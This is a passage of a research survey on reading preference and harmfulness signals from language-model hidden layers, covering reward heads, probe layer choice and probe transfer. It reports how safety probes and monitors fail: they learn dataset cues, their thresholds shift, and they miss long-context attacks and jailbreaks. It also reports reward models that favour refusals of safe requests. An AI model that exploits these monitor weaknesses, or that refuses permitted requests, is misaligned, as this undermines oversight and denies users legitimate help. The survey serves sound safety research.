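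Fitting a new probe at each layer avoids the main weakness of the Reward Lens. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this at a few layers of two trained reward models. Their benchmark, MRMBench, labels single replies on six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They froze each reward model and trained a linear classifier for each dimension on the hidden state of the reply's end token.

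The top layer consistently did best. This result seems to contradict the case for middle layers, but the layers they tested leave a large gap:

| Reward model | Layers tested | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| GPM-Llama-3.1-8B | 4, 12, 24, 32 | 0.13, 0.38, 0.75, 1.00 |
| GPM-Gemma-2B | 4, 8, 14, 18 | 0.22, 0.44, 0.78, 1.00 |

The experiment tested no layer between 0.44 and 0.75 in either model, although that range contains many of the best layers in ordinary models. It also tested none between 0.78 and the top, so its results can't distinguish the last layer from one slightly below it.

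Some of the tasks may be too unbalanced to compare layers well. Five of the reward models in the paper have the same accuracy on complexity, 90.9%. Two models on different backbones, UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B, have almost the same set of six scores, though not for the same tasks. This is probably because their probes always gave the most common answer. Accuracies on harmlessness range from 54.5% to 90.9%, so comparing layers on that task would be more informative than averaging over all six.

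The top-layer result is still plausible, because training a reward head at the top favours it. If the current model gives the preferred reply a probability P of winning, the gradients of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the two final hidden states are

for the preferred reply: −(1 − P)w

for the rejected reply: +(1 − P)w

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the final hidden state of the preferred reply along w and that of the rejected reply the opposite way. With P = 0.69, as in the earlier example, the push is 0.31w in each direction. Over many pairs, this makes preferred and rejected replies easier to separate at the final layer with the kind of weighted sum that a linear probe uses.

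The residual stream carries the same gradient back to earlier layers, so they can also learn to write along w. Anything they write stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and the top layer receives the total. Training doesn't guarantee that a weighted sum of a middle layer's activations will separate the replies, because later layers can still produce the separation that the loss requires at the top.

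This may also explain why results differ for other kinds of preference training. Sinha and colleagues tuned models that write replies, using methods that don't train a reward head on the final hidden state, and mostly found the best layer in the middle. Neither of the models that Chaudhury compared had a reward head either, so the large effect in their middle layers doesn't contradict the MRMBench result.

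A researcher could settle how reward-model training changes the location of preference by fitting probes at every layer of one backbone, training it as a reward model, and repeating the measurements on the same replies. If the middle-layer probes stayed equally accurate while the top-layer probes improved, training would have added a better place to read preference without destroying the old one. If the middle-layer probes became less accurate, a developer who wanted a middle-layer head would do better to start from the original backbone.

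### Neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness

Training on different preferences can also change which parts of a reward model matter. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, using three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained all the weights of each backbone on the helpful subset, the harmless subset or both, with three random seeds for each combination.

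The models trained on one subset learned something close to a rule for answering or refusing. These are unweighted averages of the accuracies that Tanwar and Atanasova report on tasks from three benchmarks:

| Training data | 17 helpfulness tasks | 5 tasks where refusing is right | 2 tasks where answering is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 51% | 10% | 92% |
| Harmless | 44% | 96% | 9% |
| Both | 50% | 66% | 61% |

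The reward models trained for harmlessness scored refusals higher even when the request was safe, and those trained for helpfulness scored answers higher even when the request was dangerous. Training for both gave a compromise. In this experiment, "harmlessness" therefore partly means a preference for refusals.

Tanwar and Atanasova use a retention score to measure what is lost when one model combines helpfulness and harmlessness. The score is the share of test items the mixed model got right, out of those that at least one single-goal model got right. It averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks. It reached 0.958 on a set of ordinary instructions and fell to 0.238 on a set where the worse reply was written to look helpful.

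These retention scores need a baseline before they can be read as a large loss. If the mixed model's successes were unrelated to those of the other two models, its retention would equal its accuracy. That accuracy was about 50% on helpfulness tasks and 61% on harmlessness tasks, close to the retention scores. A low score can also arise because the two single-goal models give opposite answers, so one of them is nearly always right.

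#### Finding the neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova studied neurons, the individual numbers in the wide inner layer of each MLP. They averaged each neuron's activation over helpful or harmless data and selected the top 10%. For all three kinds of training, most of the selected neurons were in the last third of the model's layers.

This agrees with the late contributions that Nadaf found, but it is weak evidence about where preference is located. The method selects neurons by how active they are, not by whether their activity differs between preferred and rejected replies. If neurons in late layers are generally more active, the method will select them even if their activity doesn't differ in this way.

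To test whether the selected neurons matter, Tanwar and Atanasova set them to zero. This lowered the helpful models' scores on helpfulness tasks by an average of 7 points and the harmless models' scores on harmlessness tasks by 12 points. Removing randomly chosen neurons had less effect. Removing the selected neurons also improved performance on the opposite goal, by about 5 points for the helpful models and slightly for the harmless ones. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that neurons for one goal often suppress the other.

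General damage to the reward signal would produce much the same pattern. A model with no signal left would get about half of all two-way comparisons right, so its high scores would fall and its very low scores would rise:

| Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless models, refusing dangerous requests | 95.8% | 71.9% |
| Harmless models, answering safe XSTest prompts | 5.8% | 32.8% |
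| Helpful models, hard AlpacaEval comparisons | 95.6% | 74.0% |
| Helpful models, refusing dangerous requests | 0.2% | 14.1% |

When the neurons are removed, all four scores move towards 50%. The rewards also move closer to zero, which is consistent with a weaker signal. The neurons affect the reward, but these results don't show that they represent helpfulness or harmlessness specifically.

#### Shared neurons

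About half of the neurons selected for helpfulness were also selected for harmlessness, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer. It is unclear exactly what "half" means here. The paper defines overlap as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set. Each set contains 10% of all neurons, so a 50% overlap would mean that 6.7% of all neurons are shared, but the paper reports less than 5%. The numbers fit better if nearly half of each set is shared.

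Removing the shared neurons had the largest effect in the mixed models, lowering performance by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons selected only for harmlessness lowered it by 1.2 and 0.8 points, respectively, and removing those selected only for helpfulness lowered it by 0.0 and 0.8.

The XSTest results are the best evidence that the harmlessness-only neurons have a specific role. Removing them from the mixed models lowered accuracy on prompts that the model should refuse from 87.3% to 82.3%, but raised accuracy on prompts it should answer from 62.3% to 68.5%. A weaker signal can't explain the increase, because it would move accuracy towards 50%. Instead, removing these neurons made the mixed models favour answers over refusals. The average change was small because the two opposite effects nearly cancelled.

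Tanwar and Atanasova also copied the shared neurons' activations from the single-goal models into the mixed model. They gave each task a score of +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. This suggests the same neurons can carry conflicting information about whether to refuse. The average on helpfulness tasks was only −0.04, which is little sign of a conflict.

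#### What small models can show

The study is useful for examining the effects of training because its models shared data and training settings, and its repeated seeds show whether a result depends on chance. But the effects varied widely between backbones. Removing harmlessness neurons lowered SmolLM2-1.7B's performance on harmlessness tasks by 24 points and raised GPT-2 Large's by 0.2 points.

The conflict between the goals may also shrink in larger models. On the HH-RLHF validation data, the mixed SmolLM2 models scored 6 points below the average of their two single-goal counterparts at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. GPT-2 shows no such trend. A small model may have to reuse neurons because it has few, so reward models with 8 billion parameters or more may not share them to the same extent.

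These models also judge quality poorly. Even the helpful ones averaged only 51% on the helpfulness tasks and did badly when a reply merely looked helpful. The experiments can therefore show how training changes a broad tendency to favour answers or refusals, but they can't locate the subtler judgments that a large reward model makes.

### Values that come from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences predate its training as a reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in the vocabulary as a possible reply.

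They then compared words about individual achievement, which psychologists group under "agency", with words about relationships, or "communion". Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. On average, the ten best-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

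The same difference was already present in the language models underneath. To compare them, Christian and colleagues scored each token by

½(p + q)(ln q − ln p)

where p and q are the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama models give it. The first factor stops tokens that neither model would ever produce from dominating the ranking. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

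New reward models built from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same preference data and settings, differed most in their values at the start of training. The gap narrowed over the first few thousand steps, then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and models based on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma models at that point.

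The training method may have helped the gap persist. Christian and colleagues used LoRA, which limits how much training can change the backbone. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs still had a striking gap, but their training included a term to preserve the original model's ability to write text. It is unclear how much of the gap would survive ordinary training of all the weights on that much data.

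A direction in a reward model's hidden states may reflect the backbone's pretraining as much as the human labels. This fits Galatolo and Beloucif's finding that preference tuning barely changed probe accuracy. Christian and colleagues didn't compare layers, so their results don't show whether a middle-layer head would inherit more of the backbone's biases than a final-layer one. A developer choosing between two backbones should test both for these biases, since benchmark accuracy can be similar even when the biases differ.

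### What ArmoRM's labelled heads measure

ArmoRM relies directly on its backbone's existing features. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes saving those features and fitting the 19 heads to them by linear regression on a CPU. With the network that weights the heads, the model scored 89.0 on RewardBench. Linear heads on the last layer can therefore work well even if the backbone stays fixed while they are fitted.

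Each head has a label, which seems to offer a way of seeing why a reply received its score. An informal audit tested whether the heads deserve their labels by checking how often each one scored the better reply higher. The results depended heavily on the data:

| Head | HH-RLHF | Pairs chosen to differ mainly in the labelled quality |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
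| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |

The pairs in the last column came from HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate human ratings for five qualities. In each pair, the replies differed by at least two points on the labelled quality and by at most one on the others. The safety head likewise had an accuracy of only 52.0% on the HH-RLHF pairs but 85.1% on RewardBench.

Heads that score below 50% on HH-RLHF may still be working correctly. The audit used the first 800 pairs, which probably all come from the harmless subset because the standard download begins with it. People often preferred a short refusal in that subset, so an accurate verbosity head should often favour the rejected reply. The helpfulness head may do so for the same reason.

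The good results on HelpSteer2 are also less independent than they look, because ArmoRM's published list of heads shows that these three were trained on the original HelpSteer, whose ratings cover the same five qualities. The complexity figure comes from only 35 pairs. For some other heads, the audit used labels that aren't in the published list, including "engagement" and "depth", so its results can't confirm or refute what those heads measure.

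The audit also fitted probes to the final hidden state to predict whether each head's score was above its median, and they reached accuracies of 74% to 92%. High accuracy was almost guaranteed, because every head is a weighted sum of the same hidden state. A test of what a head measures needs labels from outside the model and pairs that differ in the quality the head's name describes.

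## Testing whether a safety probe carries over to new data

Accuracy on one dataset can be a poor guide to accuracy on another, as it was for ArmoRM's labelled heads, and the best layer may also differ between datasets. Most of the layer comparisons so far used test data from the same source as the training data, but a deployed probe or reward head has to process text from other sources. Transfer means accuracy on datasets that were not used to fit the probe or choose its layer. Researchers have tested it mainly on probes for harmful requests.

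### Fitting on one dataset and testing on others

A transfer study needs several datasets that different people collected in different ways. The researcher sets some aside as targets, uses the rest as sources, and then takes four steps:

1. Fit a probe at every layer on a source dataset.
2. Choose the layer, the penalty and any threshold with source data alone.
3. Test the chosen probe on every target.
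4. Test the probes from all the other layers on the same targets, and publish every score.

The fourth step shows how transfer varies with depth, but the layer has already been chosen by then. Reporting the layer that did best on the target data instead would again inflate the result by picking the best of many scores.

The results fit naturally in one table per layer, with a row for each dataset used to fit a probe and a column for each dataset used to test it. Four datasets and 32 layers require 128 probes and give 512 scores. The diagonal cells show ordinary accuracy, measured on held-out examples from the source dataset, and the other cells show transfer. A row of low scores suggests that the probe learned a shortcut from that source, while a column of low scores suggests that the target is hard or has noisy labels. If the diagonal score for a target is high at layer 16 but a probe transferred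 from another dataset does badly on it there, the layer contains the judgment but the transferred direction doesn't capture it.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) divides its source data into three parts, one for fitting the probes, one for selecting among them and one for verifying the result. It completes all three steps before testing the probes on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. Bajwa and Poesio used a simpler rule for their safety probes. They chose the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUC on the training data, then tested on separate datasets without changing the layer.

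Baselines need to be checked as carefully as probes. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-8B seemed to beat a language-model judge by 0.818 in AUC. The judge's scores had the wrong sign, and correcting it raised the judge's AUC from 0.150 to 0.938 and cut the probe's lead to 0.030.

### When source accuracy picks the wrong layer

Suppose a researcher fits preference probes at two layers and gets these accuracies. The numbers are invented:

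| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 68% | 63% |
| Final layer | 71% | 60% |

The final layer has the highest accuracy on the source data, but choosing it lowers accuracy on the target data by three points. The researcher followed the rule against looking at the target data, but selected the layer for its accuracy on familiar data when the goal was accuracy on unfamiliar data.

A researcher with several source datasets can make a better choice of layer without using the target data. They fit the probes on all the sources but one, score every layer on the one left out, and repeat until each source has been left out once. They pick the layer with the best average score and use it for the target. Tsatsos applied this idea within XSTest, choosing the layer by its accuracy on types of prompt that were not in the probe's training data.

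The researcher also needs enough target pairs to tell whether a three-point gap is real. The standard error is again about √(s/n), where s is the share of the n pairs that only one layer gets right, so the gap equals two standard errors when n = 4s / 0.03². With exactly that many pairs, however, chance would push the measured gap below two standard errors about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the 4 becomes (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84:

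| Pairs that only one layer gets right | Pairs for a gap of two standard errors | Pairs for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 440 | 870 |
| 20% | 890 | 1,740 |
| 30% | 1,330 | 2,610 |

We need to test more targets to learn whether the middle layer would also win on a different one, because more pairs from the same target can't show this. Even with five independent targets, if the two layers were equally good, one of them would win on all five in one of every 16 studies on average.

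### Ranking can survive when a threshold fails

A safety filter has to flag a request or let it through, so it needs a threshold as well as a score. AUC measures only the ranking, and a shift in all the scores leaves the ranking intact. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is then Φ(gap / √2), where the gap is the distance between the two means. In the following example, every score on the target is 1.5 lower than on the source, and the threshold stays at 1:

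| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of harmless requests | 0 | −1.5 |
| Mean score of harmful requests | 2 | 0.5 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 84% | 31% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 16% | 0.6% |

Moving the threshold to −0.5 would fully restore the filter. Without labelled target data, though, nobody would know where to move it.

Tsatsos measured a shift like this with probes trained on XSTest. At a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal. The probes also ranked prompts less well, with AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840 against harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 0.944 to 0.998 against ordinary Alpaca instructions.

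A probe with a high AUC can also miss most attacks at the strict thresholds that deployed filters need. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested their basic probe for Gemma-4-12B on AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. It had an AUC of 98.0% but caught only 21.0% of attacks when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts had been normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with that AUC would have caught about 72%. Some harmless prompts must therefore have had unusually high scores.

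The fairest threshold for comparing a probe with another detector is one at which both raise the same number of false alarms. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets each probe's threshold so that the probe flags as many harmless prompts as the model refuses. At those thresholds, the probes had no advantage over the model's refusals.

These shifts affect preference accuracy less, because a change that moves both replies' scores equally doesn't change which one ranks higher. They can still cause errors if a developer rejects every reply whose reward falls below a fixed threshold.

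### Probes that learned the dataset

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for harmful requests mostly learn surface patterns. They trained classifiers on the last token's final-layer hidden state in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The ranges below cover all seven models:

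| Test data | Correct after training on BeaverTailsEval | Correct after training on ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the same datasets | 99.2–100% | 98.8–99.4% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79.2–87.6% | 89.0–95.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 10.5–30.5% | 0.0–7.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |

Wang and colleagues describe the drops in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, although some on Dolly were as small as 4. Each new test set contains only one class, so these accuracies depend heavily on the threshold. A shift in scores could put most harmful requests below the threshold even if they still scored higher than harmless ones.

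A shift can't explain everything, however. After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the probes for six of the seven models flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. If the probes had still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, they would have flagged a larger share of the harmful ones at any threshold. One possible reason is that the probes learned to tell questions from instructions, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas AdvBench, like Alpaca, is written largely as instructions.

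Three further tests point to surface patterns:

- **Word counts.** A naive Bayes classifier, which used only counts of words and short phrases, scored 84% to 100% on data like its training set, and mostly above 95%.
- **Harmless copies.** Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request and keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly treated only 8% to 37% of these copies as harmless. After GPT-4o also rephrased them, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%.
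- **Alarming words.** The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench correctly. The probes had evidently learned an easier way to separate their two training datasets than by harmfulness. This is a strong objection to training a probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, but a weaker objection to reading harmfulness from hidden states at all.

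Using more training datasets helps, but does not remove the problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary requests, and tested on each dataset after training on the other 17. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 in this test. The gap between the two scores ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models.

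Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset was enough to predict the label. A classifier on the final layer's hidden states identified the dataset 89.1% of the time. Deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset made transfer 1.75 points worse, while deleting random directions made almost no difference, so the cues for dataset and harm seem to overlap. Some of the fall in AUC may also come from shifted scores, because the published figure pools the outputs of separately trained probes.

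Averages conceal large differences between targets. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides malicious instructions in the output of software tools, but only 42.8% of HarmBench. The probe for the small Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

Transfer may also depend on the kind of judgment. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to models' responses on four collections of dilemmas, choosing the layer on validation data. On a different collection, probes for the models' ratings of single options did much better than a baseline with scrambled labels, but probes for choices between two options did slightly worse than the baseline. The labels came from models, not people, but the result is still a reason for concern about reward heads, which also have to compare two options.

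### Changes that improved transfer

David and Fomin improved transfer by appending a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the instruction. The system then discarded the instruction, so the reply to the user stayed the same.

David and Fomin tested the method on 13 benchmarks, leaving out one at a time. The average AUC rose by 3.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 in Qwen3.5-9B, which had less room to improve. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. The benefit to ranking therefore came mainly from asking for a classification, whatever the categories. Naming the real categories helped more at the strict threshold, where it raised the detection rate for attacks by 20 points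 in Llama and 24 in Gemma. David and Fomin don't conclude that their probes detect harmfulness itself, so their result only partly answers Wang and colleagues.

Google's probes for Gemini show that the way a probe combines tokens can matter a great deal. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They deliberately took their validation and test data from different distributions, so that the threshold had to survive a shift. These are some of the resulting error rates:

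| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Purpose-written jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Selected probe, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over all tokens, which dilutes the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 90-token attack makes up 0.01% of the tokens averaged. The selected probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It was trained only on short prompts, which avoided training on long ones at 22 times the cost.

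The jailbreaks remained difficult, but the probe could still save money as a first stage. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work.

A simpler way of fitting the probe can also help. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) trained probes for nine models on six safety benchmarks and tested them on a seventh. On familiar benchmarks, combining difference-of-means directions from several layers did worse than the best single-layer probe in every model. On the unfamiliar benchmark, the combination did better, with an average AUC of 0.889 compared with 0.842. It also matched a method that optimised the boundary at each layer. Optimisation may have fitted the probes to details of the training benchmarks that did not recur elsewhere.

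### Moving a probe to another model

Developers often replace a model with a new version, and fitting a new probe each time takes labelled data and computation. Tsatsos tested whether the old probe would still work. Tsatsos trained a harmfulness probe on each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied it unchanged to two successors of that model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger model R1.

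The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

Simple geometry explains much of this resilience. If a direction rotates by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the probe keeps cos θ of the separation between the classes. At 35 degrees, that is 82%. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a separation of 1.81 standard deviations, and 82% of that still gives an AUC of 0.85. On the reasoning models, the probes kept even more of the separation, 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation went in directions the probe ignores. Control directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the change wasn't specific to safety.

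The thresholds transferred less well than the ranking. At their default threshold, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. A developer could therefore keep an old probe's direction but would need new data to set its threshold.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested probes on replies instead of requests, which is closer to what a reward head has to do. They fine-tuned six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. Such training can make a model harmful on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. For each version, they fitted a probe to separate its harmful replies from its harmless ones, then applied the probe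 to replies from the other five. All 30 combinations did better than chance. However, the versions had all answered the same 350 questions, so a probe could have gained some accuracy by recognising questions that tended to provoke harmful replies.

### Moving a probe to another language

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models still represent harmfulness in languages with little training data, even where they refuse less often. A few labelled examples in one such language often improved a harmfulness classifier in others. For Gemma-2-9B, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.912 on the language the examples came from and 0.908 on other languages. The classifier transferred less well for Llama, where the scores were 0.804 and 0.628.

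Balani and Panda showed that transfer between languages depends on the harmless examples. They trained probes in English, translated the prompts into nine languages and tested the probes without any further fitting. The easy contrast used AdvBench and Alpaca, and the hard one used XSTest. These are the AUCs for five of the languages:

| Language | Easy, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard, Aya-Expanse-8B |
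|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

With easy examples alone, the probe would seem to work in every language. With hard ones, it is close to chance in Amharic.

Poor translation could also explain the drop in AUC. To test this, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese matched almost equally well, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Translation quality in general is therefore a less likely cause. But the measure compares characters, and XSTest prompts often depend on a word with two meanings. A translation could match the original closely and still turn killing a Python process into killing a snake,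 which would make safe and unsafe prompts harder to tell apart.

Balani and Panda read the last token before the answer, where refusal can also be read, so some of the fall may reflect a weaker tendency to refuse in these languages rather than a weaker representation of harm.

### Where transfer peaked

Many of these studies can't show which layer transfers best. Kramár and colleagues used one fixed middle layer. Balani and Panda chose their layers using English data and reported scores for the other languages only at those layers. *Geometry-Lite* compared one layer with several. Chetvergov and colleagues reported transfer at layers chosen on validation data.

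*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) gives the clearest support for reading the middle layers, although its probes predicted uncertainty rather than harm. Most layers did about equally well on data similar to the training set. On less similar data, accuracy fell substantially in the early and final layers but fell less in the middle ones. Testing only on similar data would have given little reason to avoid the final layer.

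*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) moved probes for five safety concepts between separately trained models, after learning how to map one model's hidden states onto the other's. Together with the studies already described, it gives the following evidence on depth:

| Study | What changed | Layers compared on the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Dataset | First, middle and last, in three models | Middle ahead of last by 4.2 and 2.6 points in two models, behind by 10.0 in Llama |
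| Fomin | Dataset | 28th and 32nd of 32 | 82.3% and 81.8% correct |
| David and Fomin | Dataset | Two per model | Earlier layer ahead by 2.9 AUC points in Gemma, 1.2 in Llama and 0.7 in Qwen |
| *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* | Dataset and task | Early to final | Middle layers most robust |
| Tsatsos | Successor model | Every layer | AUC fell by at most 0.030 at any layer |
| Weckauff and colleagues | Fine-tuned version | Every eighth layer | Peak between layers 32 and 48 of 64, slight decline at the end |
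| *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* | Separately trained model | Four per model | Middle of Qwen-14B best; in transfer to Mistral, the source's last layer best |

The figures for David and Fomin are averages over four kinds of probe without the added instruction. The earlier layer did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In Llama, the later layer is the last one, so the Llama results compare the earlier layer directly with the default position. With the added instruction, the earlier layers' advantage was usually smaller.

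The results from Wang and colleagues are harder to interpret because they measured only the share of AdvBench prompts that each probe flagged. A layer's probe could flag few prompts because its scores had shifted, even if it generally ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. With about 500 prompts, the leads of 2.6 and 4.2 points might also be partly due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the 10-point lead of Llama's last layer, but that layer was slightly worse than the 28th in both Fomin's test and David and Fomin's test.

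Together, the profiles modestly favour layers before the last, with the best range often starting near mid-depth. Weckauff and colleagues' probes performed best at 50% to 75% of depth, both on the model that supplied the training data and on another version of it, so moving the probe did not noticeably change the best layer.

The choice of layer usually matters less than the training data. In the direct comparisons by Fomin and by David and Fomin, moving to an earlier layer raised scores by an average of half a point to three points. Leaving a dataset out of training lowered the scores of Fomin's probes by at least eight points. *ForeSight* (2026), which predicts whether a model is about to produce a harmful reply, found no gain from using a layer other than the last. Average accuracy across its datasets was 71.5% with the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 70.9% with the layer selected as best.

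The advantage of earlier layers may also shrink as models grow. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the best layer for a truth probe was between 64% and 80% of the way through the model in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. Using that layer instead of the last one reduced the error by 0.084 at half a billion parameters but by only 0.018 at 72 billion. The probes were tested on data similar to their training data, so the trend may not hold for transfer to new data. Still, a gain measured in a small model could overstate the gain in a large one.

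## Reward heads on middle layers compared with the final layer

Earlier layers had a small advantage in the transfer tests of safety probes, but most of those probes judged requests, whereas a reward head must rank replies. A fair test would fit the same kind of head to a middle layer and to the final layer of one model, then score both on datasets that weren't used to fit the heads or choose the layer. Few studies come close to this, and the closest used models that process images as well as text. In one of them, the head on the earlier layer led by 5.8 percentage points on the benchmark the researchers had used to choose the layer, but by only 2.1 points on a new one.

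### Early linear rewards

Researchers read rewards from the hidden states of frozen models before they compared layers closely. Q-Probe (2024) samples several replies from a language model, scores each with a linear function of its hidden state, and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(score / temperature). At a temperature of 1, its choice between two replies follows the Bradley-Terry model. SWIFT (2025) computes a score and a weight for every token in a reply from that token's hidden states at many layers, and uses the weighted average of the scores as the reward.

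In both methods, a small linear map helped choose among replies. The main comparisons were with other ways of choosing, so the results provide little evidence about which layer a reward head should read.

The main results from Maiya and colleagues also come from the final layer, whose output their probes read by default. With 5,000 labelled examples, these probes judged text quality and common-sense reasoning better than Gemma 2 models fine-tuned on the same number of examples. Like ArmoRM's heads, they did well on a frozen final layer, and the plateau in the separate layer sweep gives no reason to read an earlier one.

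### Caption judging in frozen vision-language models

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They put a linear head on Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They froze the backbone and trained the head on the mean hidden state over the reply's tokens. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the head had only 2,048 weights.

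The training used no human preference labels. The preferred text was a caption from the web, and the rejected text was usually an altered copy of it. One alteration changed "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Others reordered the clauses or replaced the end of the caption with the end of another caption. A small share of the rejected texts were captions of different images. The loss was Bradley-Terry, but it compared each preferred caption in a batch of eight with all eight rejected texts.

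To find the best layer, Li, Fan and colleagues briefly trained a head on every layer and compared the heads on Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark of replies to questions about images. They then trained full-length heads on the chosen layers. They also applied the method to GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from another family:

| Backbone | Layers | Layer read | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28 | 24 | 0.86 |
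| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36 | 30 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 24 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64 | 52 | 0.81 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 40 | 28 | 0.70 |

The chosen layers were 4 to 12 below the top, in the upper third of each model rather than the middle. Three of the five are well above the 20% to 70% depth range that Skean recommended for text embeddings. Performance was nearly flat for several layers around each peak, so the exact choice of layer matters little.

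The 5.8-point gain comes from the 4-billion-parameter model, for which the paper gives the most detailed comparison:

| Test for Qwen3-VL-4B | Layer 30 | Last layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 63.3% | 57.5% | +5.8 |
| VL-RewardBench, all 1,247 pairs | 68.0% | 65.9% | +2.1 |
| VL-RewardBench, 749 hallucination pairs | 77.4% | 70.0% | +7.4 |
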